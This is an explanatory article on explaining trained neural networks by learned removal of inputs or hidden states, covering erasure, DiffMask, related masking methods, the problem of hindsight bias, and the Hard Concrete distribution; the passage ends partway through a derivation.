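# Explaining a trained model by learned removal of its inputs or hidden states, and the problem of hindsight bias

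## Explaining a prediction by removing parts of the input

Learned removal identifies which parts of an input a trained neural network relied on to make a prediction. A second, much smaller network receives the vectors that the trained network computes and marks parts of the input for deletion. It is trained to delete as much as possible without changing the prediction, and the remaining parts are the explanation. Researchers in Amsterdam and Edinburgh developed a version for language models in 2020 to fix problems with an older method, erasure, which searches separately for the smallest part of each input that is enough to preserve the prediction. Erasure is very slow. It is also prone to an error that the same researchers named hindsight bias. Because the search starts from a known prediction, it will treat most of the input as unnecessary, including parts that the network used to reach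 that prediction.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every position, usually mixing in information from other positions. The vector for one position at one layer is called a hidden state. A last step turns hidden states into an output, such as a probability for each possible label. For example, a model that labels reviews as positive or negative might be given the review "slow but warm and funny". The token "warm" enters as a vector for that word alone. A few layers later, the hidden state at the same position may also carry the information that "slow but" came before it.

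Post hoc explanation means explaining a model after its training, without altering it. Much of this work is attribution, which gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 methods that explain a model by simulating the absence of parts of its input. Erasure belongs to this family and looks for the parts that could be left out entirely.

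### The smallest part that keeps the prediction

The formal version comes from De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*. Let x be an input of n tokens and f(x) the model's output. A mask z is a list of n values, one per token, in which zero means removed. The masked input x̂ has at each position

x̂ᵢ = zᵢ · xᵢ + (1 − zᵢ) · b,

so that a token with zᵢ = 1 stays as it was and a token with zᵢ = 0 gives way to a baseline vector b, a stand-in for "nothing here". Erasure then looks for the mask with the fewest non-zero values, subject to

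D(f(x) ‖ f(x̂)) ≤ m,

where D is a divergence, a number that grows as two probability distributions move apart, and m is the tolerance. Some tolerance is necessary because the output of a neural network varies smoothly with its input, so that almost any removal shifts the probabilities a little. A set of tokens that meets the condition is a sufficient subset: it produces the original prediction on its own.

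Suppose that the review model behaves as follows. The figures are invented; the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with natural logarithms.

| Words kept | Probability of "positive" | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|
| slow but warm and funny | 0.90 | 0 |
| slow but … and funny | 0.88 | 0.002 |
| slow but warm and … | 0.88 | 0.002 |
| … but warm and funny | 0.97 | 0.053 |
| slow but … and … | 0.15 | 1.40 |
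| warm | 0.93 | 0.006 |
| (nothing) | 0.50 | 0.37 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, erasure returns the single word "warm". If "funny" alone also gives 0.93, it is an equally good answer, and the choice between them is arbitrary.

De Cao and colleagues trace erasure to *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016), which set word-vector dimensions, hidden units or whole words to zero and measured how much worse the model did. That paper also searched for the fewest words whose removal changes the label, whereas De Cao and colleagues look for the fewest words that are enough to preserve it. These sets can differ. In the review, the model still returns "positive" after losing either "warm" or "funny", so both must be removed to change the label, but keeping one of them is enough to preserve it.

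### The cost of searching, and the trouble with shortcuts

An input of n tokens has 2ⁿ possible masks, so the five-token review has 32. A sentence of 25 tokens has 33,554,432, and trying them all at a thousand model runs per second would take a little over nine hours. At 50 tokens, it would take more than 35,000 years. De Cao and colleagues used exact search as a reference in one experiment, but only for sentences of up to 25 words, which made up 54% of their data.

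Even a better algorithm is unlikely to find the smallest sufficient subset efficiently in every case. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proved that this problem is NP-complete for networks with the common ReLU activation, even when a fixed baseline replaces the removed parts. No known method solves NP-complete problems without explosive growth in running time in the worst case. For an input with n parts, even getting within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest size is NP-hard for any ε above zero. Returning the entire input is already within a factor of n, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to guarantee a much better result.

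Stricter definitions of sufficiency make the problem harder. If the prediction has to hold whatever values the removed parts take, then even checking one candidate subset is co-NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons, according to *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020). A weaker goal is to find a sufficient subset with no smaller sufficient subset inside it. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for a neural network, at least when the replacement values come from a finite dataset. These are worst-case results, and Bassan and colleagues note that they do not directly bound the running time of heuristics. The results do explain why people use heuristics such as input reduction, which deletes one word at a time for as long as the label holds.

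The heuristic that needs the least compute is leave-one-out, which removes each part in turn, scores it by the change in the model's output, and puts it back. For a language model that answers from a collection of sources, *AttriBoT* (2024) defines a source's score as the log-probability of the response with all sources present, minus the log-probability without that source. This takes one run per source plus one for the full context, which is still a lot of compute when the context is long.

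This score can be informative. Li and colleagues used a relative version of it on movie reviews and found that their bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network typical of 2016, was most sensitive to losing words like "masterpiece" and "dreadful". Some scores were negative, meaning the model did better without the word. One such word was "bonehead" in the strongly positive review "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".

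Leave-one-out fails when two parts provide the same evidence. In the invented review, removing either "warm" or "funny" alone lowers the log-probability by only 0.022, so each word looks almost irrelevant, but removing both lowers it by 1.79. This is usually called saturation. One piece of evidence has already pushed the output about as far as it will go, so the second adds little. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports a real example, an utterance whose classification stays the same when any single word is removed.

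The problem persists in larger models. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied questions about long documents in which the same fact appears more than once, say in a chart and again in the text. They first covered only the passage that a benchmark lists as the evidence, and then covered every passage that states the fact. Across four models, 76–94% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the listed passage was covered, and 20–53% did when every passage was covered. So for 41–56% of correct answers, a test that covers one region finds it unnecessary even though the answer depends on the fact it contains. The figure was 41% for GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the four. The samples are small, with 25 to 32 answers per model. Yuan and colleagues also arranged the inputs so that a copy was always present, so the percentages describe documents with copies and are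 of little use for judging documents in general. In one of their two benchmarks, about a fifth of the questions had such a copy.

### What removal guarantees

Researchers kept returning to removal despite the computation it requires, partly because it matches an ordinary way of reasoning about causes. Covert and colleagues connect it to the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which one compares a case where a factor is present with a case where it is absent and attributes the difference to that factor.

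Removal also offers a technical guarantee. Once a baseline vector that does not depend on the token replaces it, no information about the token can reach the new output. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, contrast this with explanations built from attention weights or gradients, which cannot guarantee that the model ignores whatever scores low. Attention weights are the proportions in which a layer mixes information from different positions, and a small proportion still lets information through. A gradient measures how fast the output changes under a tiny change to the input. It can be close to zero for a part that matters a great deal, since the output may be flat near the current input and steep further away. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists this as a weakness of any purely local method.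 Several groups trusted removal enough to use it as the ground truth for grading other explanations.

But the guarantee covers only the second run, on the masked input, and the first run is the one that needs explaining. In the table, deleting "slow" alone moves the probability from 0.90 to 0.97, which exceeds the tolerance, so the word affected the original output. Erasure still discards it, because deleting "funny" as well moves the probability back toward 0.90. Although "warm" is enough to keep the probability within the tolerance, it is not the only word the model used in the first run.

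The same mistake is easy to make with duplicated evidence. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) describes an image test with two patches, either of which is enough for the full prediction. Extremal Perturbation, a method that fits a mask to one image and keeps as little of the image as it can, tended to select one patch and assign no importance to the other. Yuan and colleagues make the general point that if two regions contain the same information, masking one, the other or both will never reveal which one the model used.

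### Hindsight bias

De Cao and colleagues call this error hindsight bias. They write that being able to drop an input "does not mean that the model 'knows' it can be dropped", or that the model made no use of it while processing the example. In their work, a model "knows" at some layer that a token is dispensable if the hidden states computed up to that layer are enough to predict that it is. At the bottom of the network, the vector for "warm" contains no information from the other words, so it can't show that "funny" is redundant. A search over masks isn't limited to what the hidden states show at a given layer. It tries deletions, compares each result with the model's final answer, and keeps the ones that preserve that answer.

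Schlichtkrull and colleagues study models that operate on graphs, where the parts to remove are edges. They argue that erasure is prone to a form of overfitting because it optimizes each example separately. It prunes edges that are not superfluous whenever some smaller subgraph would yield a similar prediction. Overfitting normally means that a model learns accidental patterns in its training data. In erasure, the training data amount to a single input with a known answer, and the accidental pattern is that some fragment of the input happens to give the same answer.

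Both groups borrowed the term from psychology, where hindsight bias is the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were.

The two descriptions are compatible but suggest different remedies. If the problem is fitting one example at a time, the remedy is amortization, which means training one explainer on many inputs so that it has to learn rules that hold across them. If the problem is using information that the model did not yet have, the remedy is to deny the explainer look-ahead, meaning access to later layers or the final prediction. Schlichtkrull and colleagues adopt both remedies, as does DiffMask, the method from De Cao and colleagues. Even with both, a token the explainer finds dispensable may not be one the model left unused, because hidden states might contain enough information to show that a token is irrelevant while the model still processes it. Such an explainer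 can show that the model had enough information to ignore a token, but not that it did ignore it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Someone who reads that the model called the review positive because of "warm" will probably find the explanation reasonable, but that is no evidence that it is right. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for separating two properties that earlier work had often treated as one. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. To illustrate the danger, the paper describes a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but false explanation. An absurd-looking explanation would do less harm because the judge would distrust it.

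Jacovi and Goldberg reject scoring explanations by their overlap with the words people mark as justifying a label. If people could see how the model reached its decision, they argue, nobody would need the explanation. Annotators can only give their view of how the task ought to be done. If a model labels reviews by some quirk of punctuation, an accurate explanation would get a bad score, and a false one that highlighted the marked words would get a good one. De Cao and colleagues add that they want explanations to detect a model's deficiencies, which usually appear where it does not behave as a person would.

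Measuring whether explanations help people work with a model does not show whether the explanations reflect the model's computation either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its predictions.

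The obvious way to test an explanation without human judgment is to remove parts of the input. If an explanation ranks certain words as most important, we can delete them and see whether the prediction changes (comprehensiveness), or keep only those words and see whether it stays the same (sufficiency). Jacovi and Goldberg describe both checks. Sufficiency is of little help with hindsight bias, because a mask that erasure has fitted to one input passes the check by construction. For example, "warm" is sufficient whatever the model did with "slow". Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that a strictly faithful explanation will ever exist, and ask for degrees of faithfulness instead. Measuring those degrees still requires something to compare against, and De Cao and colleagues concede that the true explanation is generally unknown for real tasks and complex models. They therefore began with a task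 artificial enough that they could work out what the model must have done.

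## What a mask fitted to a single input finds

Removing parts of a single input often leaves a fragment that makes no sense to a person, while the model stays about as confident as before. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* with input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the least important word and stops when another deletion would change the prediction. They measured importance by a word's leave-one-out score. Computing this exactly takes one model run per word at every step, so they estimated it with the dot product of each word's vector and the gradient of the output at that word. The estimate gives all the scores in one forward and one backward pass, and it picked the same words for deletion as the exact method. A beam search, which follows several candidate deletions at once, found even shorter inputs.

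They tried it on models from 2017 for three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph (the SQuAD dataset), answering questions about a picture (VQA), and judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI). They shortened the question or, for SNLI, the second sentence, and left the paragraph, picture or first sentence whole.

In one SQuAD paragraph, John Jacob Astor IV invests $100,000 for Tesla to develop a lighting system, but Tesla spends it on his Colorado Springs experiments. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to the single word "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, 2.27 words of a SQuAD question remained, compared with 2.30 of a VQA question and 1.50 of an SNLI sentence.

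Feng and colleagues then gave crowd workers 200 examples per task that the model had got right. One group saw the originals and another saw the reduced versions, which the model still got right by construction.

| Task | People's score, original | People's score, reduced |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| VQA (%) | 76.1 | 40.6 |
| SNLI, "follows" (%) | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, "contradicts" (%) | 76.2 | 60.6 |
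| SNLI, "neither" (%) | 55.4 | 52.7 |

Scores for "neither" barely changed, perhaps because it is the natural guess when a sentence is too short to support any other answer. Workers who had to choose between the reduced version and one with randomly deleted words picked each almost equally often.

Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, because the models had never been trained to be unsure about fragments. To fix this, they trained the models further, rewarding them for spreading their probability evenly over the possible answers whenever the input was a reduced one. Accuracy on ordinary SQuAD questions hardly changed (77.4 before, 78.0 after), but the average reduced question grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words. Reduction of the Tesla question now stopped at "spend Astor money on ?", where the model's confidence was 0.52, and people's score on reduced questions rose from 31.7 to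 51.6. Further training on randomly shortened questions brought no such improvement.

### Images with 95% of their pixels masked

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found the same thing in image classifiers. They looked for small sets of pixels that keep the probability of the predicted class above a threshold when an average value replaces every other pixel. For CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes), they used backward selection, which tries masking each remaining pixel, permanently masks the one whose masking lowers the confidence least, and repeats.

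They then kept only the 5% of pixels removed last, about 51 out of 1,024. A ResNet20, a small convolutional network designed in 2015, correctly classified 92.5% of both the full and the masked test images. Its confidence in the predicted class was on average 0.035 higher on the masked images. With a random 5% of the pixels, its accuracy was 10%, no better than chance. Four people shown the selected 5% of pixels from 100 images averaged 19.2% accuracy, compared with roughly 94% for people shown full images. Carter and colleagues call the problem overinterpretation, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in regions with no meaningful feature.

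Backward selection is far too slow for ImageNet photographs. At 299 by 299 pixels, a single image would need about 4 billion model runs. Carter and colleagues therefore developed a version with batched gradients:

1. With nothing masked, compute the gradient of the confidence with respect to the mask. This estimates, for every pixel at once, how the confidence would change if that pixel went.
2. Mask the 100 pixels whose loss should do the least harm, and put them on a stack.
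3. Recompute the gradient and repeat until the whole image is masked.
4. Restore the batches in reverse order, the last one masked first, until the confidence reaches the threshold.

That takes about 900 gradient computations per image. The last step checks the subset on the model itself, so it is always sufficient, though it can be larger than the one slow selection would find. Inception v3, another network from 2015, needed on average 9.1% of an image to reach 90% confidence. In a photograph labelled "pizza", the remaining pixels were mostly on the rim of the plate and the table behind it.

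### Fitting the mask by gradient descent

A method that deletes parts step by step cannot undo an early deletion. Several other methods give every part a value between 0 and 1 and adjust all the values together by gradient descent.

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, did this for graph neural networks, which pass messages along the edges of a graph and use them to label its nodes. Each edge i gets a trainable number mᵢ, and the sigmoid function squashes it to a mask value zᵢ between 0 and 1 that scales the edge. For a prediction y, gradient descent then minimizes

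−log P(y | graph with edges scaled by z) + size penalty + entropy penalty.

The size penalty is the sum of the mask values. The entropy penalty pushes each value toward 0 or 1, and a final threshold discards the edges with low values. A second mask does the same for node features. Because a sigmoid never returns exactly zero, every edge still carries some of its message during fitting. The discarded edges are guaranteed to carry nothing only after the threshold is applied, and gradient descent never runs on the resulting graph.

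To test the method, Ying and colleagues attached small motifs, such as five nodes in the shape of a house, to larger random graphs and labeled nodes by their position in the motif. GNNExplainer recovered the motif edges better than gradients or attention weights did, by 17.1% on average. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Ying and colleagues set the size of the explanation to the true size of the motif, so the method didn't have to discover how much to keep. Also, although the motif determines the correct label, the trained network may not have used all of it.

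Guan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*, added noise to words instead of deleting them. For a given hidden state, they fit the amount of random noise added to each word vector, making it as large as possible while keeping the hidden state close to its original value. If heavy noise on a word barely changes the hidden state, the layer has discarded most of that word's information. Unlike GNNExplainer, which tries to preserve the final answer, this method tries to preserve a hidden state, so it can follow a word's information from layer to layer. It still fits the noise separately for each sentence.

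The per-sample bottleneck of Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, puts noise inside an image classifier. At a chosen layer, it replaces each value rᵢ with

r̂ᵢ = zᵢ · rᵢ + (1 − zᵢ) · ε,

where ε is random noise with the mean and variance that this feature normally has. This is the formula for a masked input again, with noise in place of the baseline vector. The mask minimizes the classification loss plus β times an upper bound on the information, in bits, that still gets through. A larger β therefore lets less through. Every zᵢ starts at 0.993, so almost nothing is missing at first. Ten steps of gradient descent follow, each on ten copies of the image with different noise, which makes 100 model runs per explanation. The mask also needs smoothing. Without it, the fit settles on a grid, because some layers of these networks skip part of their input.

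Schulz and colleagues note that a score of zero bits guarantees that the prediction does not need the region, but information from that region "might still be used when no noise is added". They also warn that when a picture contains several instances of the object, the method may discard some of the evidence for the class.

GNNExplainer and the bottleneck make the problem worse than erasure does because they reward a high probability for the predicted class, whereas erasure requires an output close to the original one. In the invented review "slow but warm and funny", deleting only "slow" makes the model too confident to satisfy erasure's constraint, but it improves the score under the other two objectives. Schulz and colleagues observe that the probability usually ends close to 1 and infer that only evidence against the class has been removed. This does not follow, because "warm" alone gives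 0.93 even though "funny", which is evidence for the class, has been removed too.

They also trained a small network on the whole dataset to predict the mask, an early case of amortization, but recommend the per-sample version. On ResNet-50, 62% of the highest-scoring pixels from the per-sample version fell inside the box people had drawn around the object, against 48% for the trained network. The per-sample version also did better when they deleted image tiles in order of their scores (0.572 against 0.536). Amortization therefore gave worse results on these tests, but neither test can show what the model used on the untouched image, because agreement with a box measures plausibility and the deletion test measures how the model responds to further removal.

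### A mask per input in 2025

Researchers still fit masks this way. MaRC, from Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, optimizes a new mask for each text or image. Let x̂ be the masked input and x̂ᶜ its complement, which keeps what x̂ removes and removes what x̂ keeps. With L as the log-probability of the class, MaRC minimizes

−L(x̂) + L(x̂ᶜ) + size penalty + smoothness penalty.

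The first term favours masks whose kept part is sufficient. The second favours masks whose removed part is useless for predicting the class, which directly addresses duplicated evidence. Suppose the mask keeps only "warm". The complement, "slow but … and funny", still gets 0.88 for "positive", so the objective penalizes the mask. If the mask keeps both "warm" and "funny", the complement's score drops to 0.15. "Slow" remains outside the explanation because MaRC selects only evidence in favour of the class.

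The smoothness penalty favours masks in which neighbouring words have similar values. To allow this, each word has a weight that also affects the words around it, and a width that sets how far the effect reaches. Brinner and Zarrieß argue that "good" means little without the context that shows whether "not" came before it.

The tests of MaRC used movie reviews and a BERT model, a type of language model from 2018, and compared MaRC's masks with the passages that annotators had marked. They also measured sufficiency and comprehensiveness, both as a loss of probability, so lower is better for sufficiency and higher is better for comprehensiveness. Two of the comparison methods appear below: occlusion, a form of leave-one-out, and Shapley sampling, which adds words in random order and credits each with the change it causes.

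| Method | Agreement with annotated passages | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| MaRC without the complement term | 0.123 | 0.052 | 0.304 |
| MaRC without the smoothness penalty | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.535 |
| Occlusion | 0.125 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.079 | −0.015 | 0.728 |

Without the complement term, comprehensiveness falls by about two fifths. This is some of the most direct evidence that masks that only have to be sufficient remove a good deal that the model responds to.

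On 500 ImageNet images, MaRC had the best sufficiency of all the methods tested, for both a convolutional network and a vision transformer, but several methods scored better on comprehensiveness. Computing one explanation takes two to three minutes for BERT and about one minute for the image models.

Brinner and Zarrieß claim that MaRC's explanations are faithful to the model's reasoning and resemble human ones. In their results, these two properties seem to conflict somewhat. Much of the agreement with annotators comes from the smoothness penalty, but comprehensiveness is slightly better without it. Shapley sampling scores best on both removal tests but agrees with the annotators half as well as MaRC. Brinner and Zarrieß say its lead is unsurprising because Shapley sampling works much as those tests do. They also concede that if a network does not reason as people do, its explanations will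 be incomprehensible.

### A flaw in the model or in the search

Feng and colleagues and Carter and colleagues treat a tiny sufficient subset as a sign that the model is faulty. Carter and colleagues argue that if a classifier relies on 51 scattered pixels, a faithful explanation should be nonsensical, and a sensible one would mislead. De Cao and colleagues and Schlichtkrull and colleagues, by contrast, describe hindsight bias as a fault in the search. Feng and colleagues come close to this view when they write that reduced inputs resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs built to fool a model, more than they resemble explanations of the original prediction.

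The model's confidence of 0.91 on the question "did" is a defect, but the model may still have used the words "Tesla", "spend" and "money" when it read the whole question. These are separate runs, so the result on "did" does not show which words contributed to the answer to the full question.

Carter and colleagues argue that the selected pixels carry real statistical patterns. They trained new networks on only the selected 5% of each training image. A new ResNet20 scored 92.5% on test images masked the same way, while networks trained on random 5% subsets reached only about 50%. But the search used the first network's predicted class to choose the pixels, so their positions alone could indicate the class, whatever their colours. Even if the patterns are real, a new network's ability to learn from 5% of the pixels doesn't show that the first network didn't use the other 95%.

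Other results from the same paper show how much the selected pixels depend on the search. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second copy, trained from a different random start, classified them with only 25.8% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, batched gradients selected pixels near the edges of the image, unlike the slower search, though for ResNet20 the slower search selected a cluster along the bottom border because of how it broke ties. Carter and colleagues answer that every subset is verifiably sufficient, so the maps correctly show what suffices. That is right, but if two different sets of pixels suffice for the same image, we can't assume that the network used either one.

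A test that changes the removed part and leaves the rest of the input in place would separate the two readings. In another of Feng and colleagues' examples, the paragraph reports that the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and that the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and input reduction deletes "Broncos" first, without lowering the model's confidence. Feng and colleagues conclude that the model neglects the word. One could then replace "Broncos" with "Panthers" in the full question. If the model still answers "Stanford University", it did neglect the team's name, and the flaw is real. If it switches to San Jose State, it was using the name, and the reduction discarded a word that mattered. For images, one could paste the selected 5% into a picture of another class and see which class the network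 predicts. The result may well vary from one input to the next, so it would be useful to measure how often each outcome occurs.

The extra training that Feng and colleagues gave their models changed how the models responded to fragments but barely affected their accuracy on full questions, so good performance did not depend on the original behaviour on fragments. The training may also have changed how the models processed full questions, so this result does not show how the original models processed them.

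### Explanatory inversion

A more recent study asks whether explanations in general work backward from the answer. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, use the term explanatory inversion for an explanation that depends on the model's output more than on how the input led to it. Their inversion score combines two quantities. Reliance, R, is the correlation between changes in a feature's attribution and changes in the model's output when that feature is perturbed. Faithfulness, F, is the average change in output from perturbing single features, weighted by the attribution each one received. The score is

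√((R² + (1 − F)²) / 2),

so 0 is ideal and 1 is complete inversion.

They tested SHAP (a family of methods based on Shapley values), LIME (which fits a simple model around one input), integrated gradients and occlusion, but no learned masks. After training each model, they added a misleading feature to the test inputs, such as a bright pixel in the corner of every image of one class. The model could not have learned from this feature, so a good explanation should not mark it as important.

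| Data and model | Score (%), normal inputs | Score (%), misleading feature added |
|---|---|---|
| Tables (three model types) | 21.8–27.6 | 38.2–44.7 |
| Images (convolutional network) | 44.0–53.8 | 54.4–62.8 |
| Text (TinyBERT) | 58.0–62.3 | 58.5–70.8 |

Their remedy weakens any attribution that fluctuates under small perturbations which don't change the prediction. On average, it reduced the rise caused by the misleading feature by 1.8 percentage points.

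These scores are poor evidence that explanations work backward from the answer. For SHAP on normal text, R is 7.4% and F is 14.2%, which gives a score of 60.9%. With R at zero, the score would still be 60.7%, so nearly all of it comes from low faithfulness. It is also unclear whether R should count against an explanation, since an explanation that tracks the model should change when the output does. Tan and colleagues at one point describe a higher R as a sign of less inversion, although their formula counts it as a sign of more inversion.

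F misses the same effects as leave-one-out. In the invented review, perturbing "slow" moves the probability by 0.07, and perturbing "warm" or "funny" moves it by 0.02 each. If no other word matters more, no explanation, even a perfect account of what the model did, can have an F above 0.07 or an inversion score below 0.66. The misleading feature also tests whether an explanation credits a part that the model had no reason to use, which is the opposite error to hindsight bias.

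## How DiffMask learns what to remove

De Cao and colleagues call their amortized method DiffMask, short for differentiable masking. It does all its searching during training, so explaining a new input takes one run of the model plus the explainer's much smaller computation.

### From hidden states to a mask

One training step on an input x goes as follows. Layer 0 means the token vectors before any processing.

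1. Run the model on x. Store its output y and its hidden states at every layer.
2. Take a layer k. At each layer from 0 to k, a separate classifier gives every token a vote: 1 to keep it, 0 to drop it.
3. Multiply each token's votes, so that zᵢ = vᵢ(0) · vᵢ(1) · … · vᵢ(k).
4. Replace the dropped tokens with a baseline vector: x̂ᵢ = zᵢ · xᵢ + (1 − zᵢ) · b.
5. Run the model on x̂ to get a second output, ŷ.
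6. Compare ŷ with y and count the tokens kept. Adjust the classifiers and b by gradient descent, and leave the model's own parameters alone.

The procedure needs no annotations or correct labels, because the target is the model's own output. If the model misclassifies a review, the explainer learns which words are enough to reproduce the error. The procedure also needs the model's hidden states and gradients, so someone who can only send text to a model and read its replies cannot use it.

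A model with L layers has L + 1 classifiers, each a network with a single hidden layer. In the main text, each classifier receives all the hidden states up to its own layer. In the appendix, the classifier at layer k receives only token i's original vector and its hidden state at layer k when it votes on token i. A classifier that receives only one position cannot compare words by itself, which affects what one can conclude from its vote. If it drops "funny" from the invented review "slow but warm and funny" because "warm" already provides the same evidence, the model must have brought some information about "warm" to the position of "funny" by layer k.

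De Cao and colleagues liken the explainer to a probing classifier, a network that researchers train on hidden states to find out what information those states contain. Both networks have to be small, because a large one could work out things that the model never computed.

Because step 3 multiplies the votes, one zero at any layer up to k removes the token. The rationale is that a token is unnecessary if any of the hidden states up to layer k are enough to show it. The mask can therefore only lose tokens as k increases, so a plot of DiffMask's masks from the bottom layer to the top will never show a token coming back, whatever the model does. The informative part of the plot is the layer at which each token disappears.

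The baseline vector b is the same for all tokens and all inputs, and training adjusts it together with the classifiers. De Cao and colleagues learned b instead of setting it to zero because a zero vector may still carry information in a trained model.

### The objective

The explainer has the same objective as erasure, summed over a whole dataset. Training minimizes

Σₓ L0(x), subject to D(y ‖ ŷ) ≤ m for every input x,

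where L0(x) is the number of tokens with a non-zero mask value. Constrained problems of this kind are hard to solve directly for neural networks. De Cao and colleagues therefore use Lagrangian relaxation, which turns the constraint into a cost with an adjustable price:

max over λ, min over φ and b, of Σₓ [ L0(x) + λ · (D(y ‖ ŷ) − m) ].

The symbols have these roles:

- φ stands for the weights of all the classifiers. Together with b, it is what training changes in order to lower the total.
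- D and m are the divergence and the tolerance from the definition of erasure. The experimenter sets m in advance, and a larger m allows more deletion.
- λ is zero or greater and sets how much a unit of divergence costs, measured in tokens. Training changes it in the opposite direction, to raise the total.

For the invented review alone, with a tolerance of m = 0.05, keeping no words gives a divergence of 0.37 and an objective of 0.32λ. Keeping only "warm" adds one token but reduces the divergence to 0.006, so the objective is 1 − 0.044λ. While λ is below about 2.75, deleting everything gives the lower objective. But this violates the constraint, so λ rises until keeping "warm" gives the lower objective. The divergence is then below the tolerance, and λ stops rising.

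On a single input, this objective leads to the same answer as erasure, so it does not by itself prevent hindsight bias. If DiffMask avoids the bias, it must be because one explainer is shared across many inputs and can use only the hidden states it receives.

The relaxation also weakens the constraint. The original problem requires a small divergence on every input, whereas the relaxed version uses a single λ for the whole dataset and so penalizes the total divergence. A large divergence on one review can be offset by small ones on others. Even after successful training, an individual explanation may therefore fail to preserve the prediction, which can be checked by running the model on the masked input. Schlichtkrull and colleagues state this condition explicitly for GraphMask, their version of the method for graphs, where masked parts count as superfluous only if the masked run gives the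 same prediction as the original.

### Mask values that can be exactly zero

Gradient descent cannot minimize this objective directly. L0 is a count and each vote is exactly 0 or 1, so a tiny change in a classifier's weights almost never changes either, and the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The usual solution is to make the votes random and minimize the objective's average value. The classifier then returns a number γ for each token, and a higher γ makes the token more likely to stay.

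Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, faced the same problem when they pruned weights from neural networks during training. They considered several existing solutions and found a drawback in each:

- REINFORCE samples masks of zeros and ones and makes the masks with a low cost more likely. Its gradient estimates vary a lot from sample to sample. One number, the cost of the whole mask, has to serve as feedback on every token in it.
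- The straight-through estimator rounds values to 0 or 1 when running the model but ignores the rounding when computing gradients. This biases the gradients.
- The Concrete distribution replaces each random 0 or 1 with a random value in between. It gives good gradients but never returns exactly zero.

The last drawback matters for explanation because a mask value of 0.01 still lets through a small fraction of the token's vector, which later layers could amplify. Only a mask value of exactly zero guarantees that no information about a removed token reaches the second output.

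The Hard Concrete distribution, which Louizos and colleagues proposed instead, stretches the Concrete distribution so that part of it falls below zero, and then clips that part to zero. A sample takes three steps. First draw u at random between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and compute

s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + γ) / τ),

which lies between 0 and 1. Then stretch it to the range from l to r, where l is negative:

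s̄ = s · (r − l) + l.

Finally clip the result: z = min(1, max(0, s̄)).

The temperature τ controls how strongly the values gather near the two ends. All the randomness comes from u, which does not depend on the explainer. Once u is fixed, z is a deterministic function of γ, so the gradient of the divergence can pass back through the model to z and then to γ. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) describes this rearrangement, called the reparameterization trick, as a way to get unbiased gradient estimates with low variance.

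De Cao and colleagues use τ = 0.2, l = −0.2 and r = 1. With γ = 0, four draws of u would give these values.

| u | s | Stretched value | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.014 | −0.183 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.268 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| 0.60 | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.860 |
| 0.90 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At γ = 0, z is exactly zero in 42% of draws, above 0.99 in 28%, and in between in the remaining 30%. The share in between shrinks as γ moves away from zero. At γ = 5 it is about 1%, so the mask is nearly always all or nothing.

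### The probability of keeping a token

The chance that z is above zero has a simple formula, which makes the L0 penalty trainable.

The mask value is non-zero exactly when the stretched value is positive, which means s · (r − l) + l > 0, or

s > −l / (r − l).

The inverse of the sigmoid is log(s / (1 − s)). At the threshold, s is −l / (r − l) and 1 − s is r / (r − l), so the inverse sigmoid there equals log(−l / r). The condition becomes

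(log u − log(1 − u) + γ) / τ > log(−l / r),

and rearranging gives

log(u / (1 − u)) > τ · log(−l / r) − γ.

Call the right-hand side t. The inequality holds when u > sigmoid(t). Since u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, this has probability 1 − sigmoid(t), which is the same as sigmoid(−t). Hence

P(z ≠ 0) = sigmoid(γ − τ · log(−l / r)).

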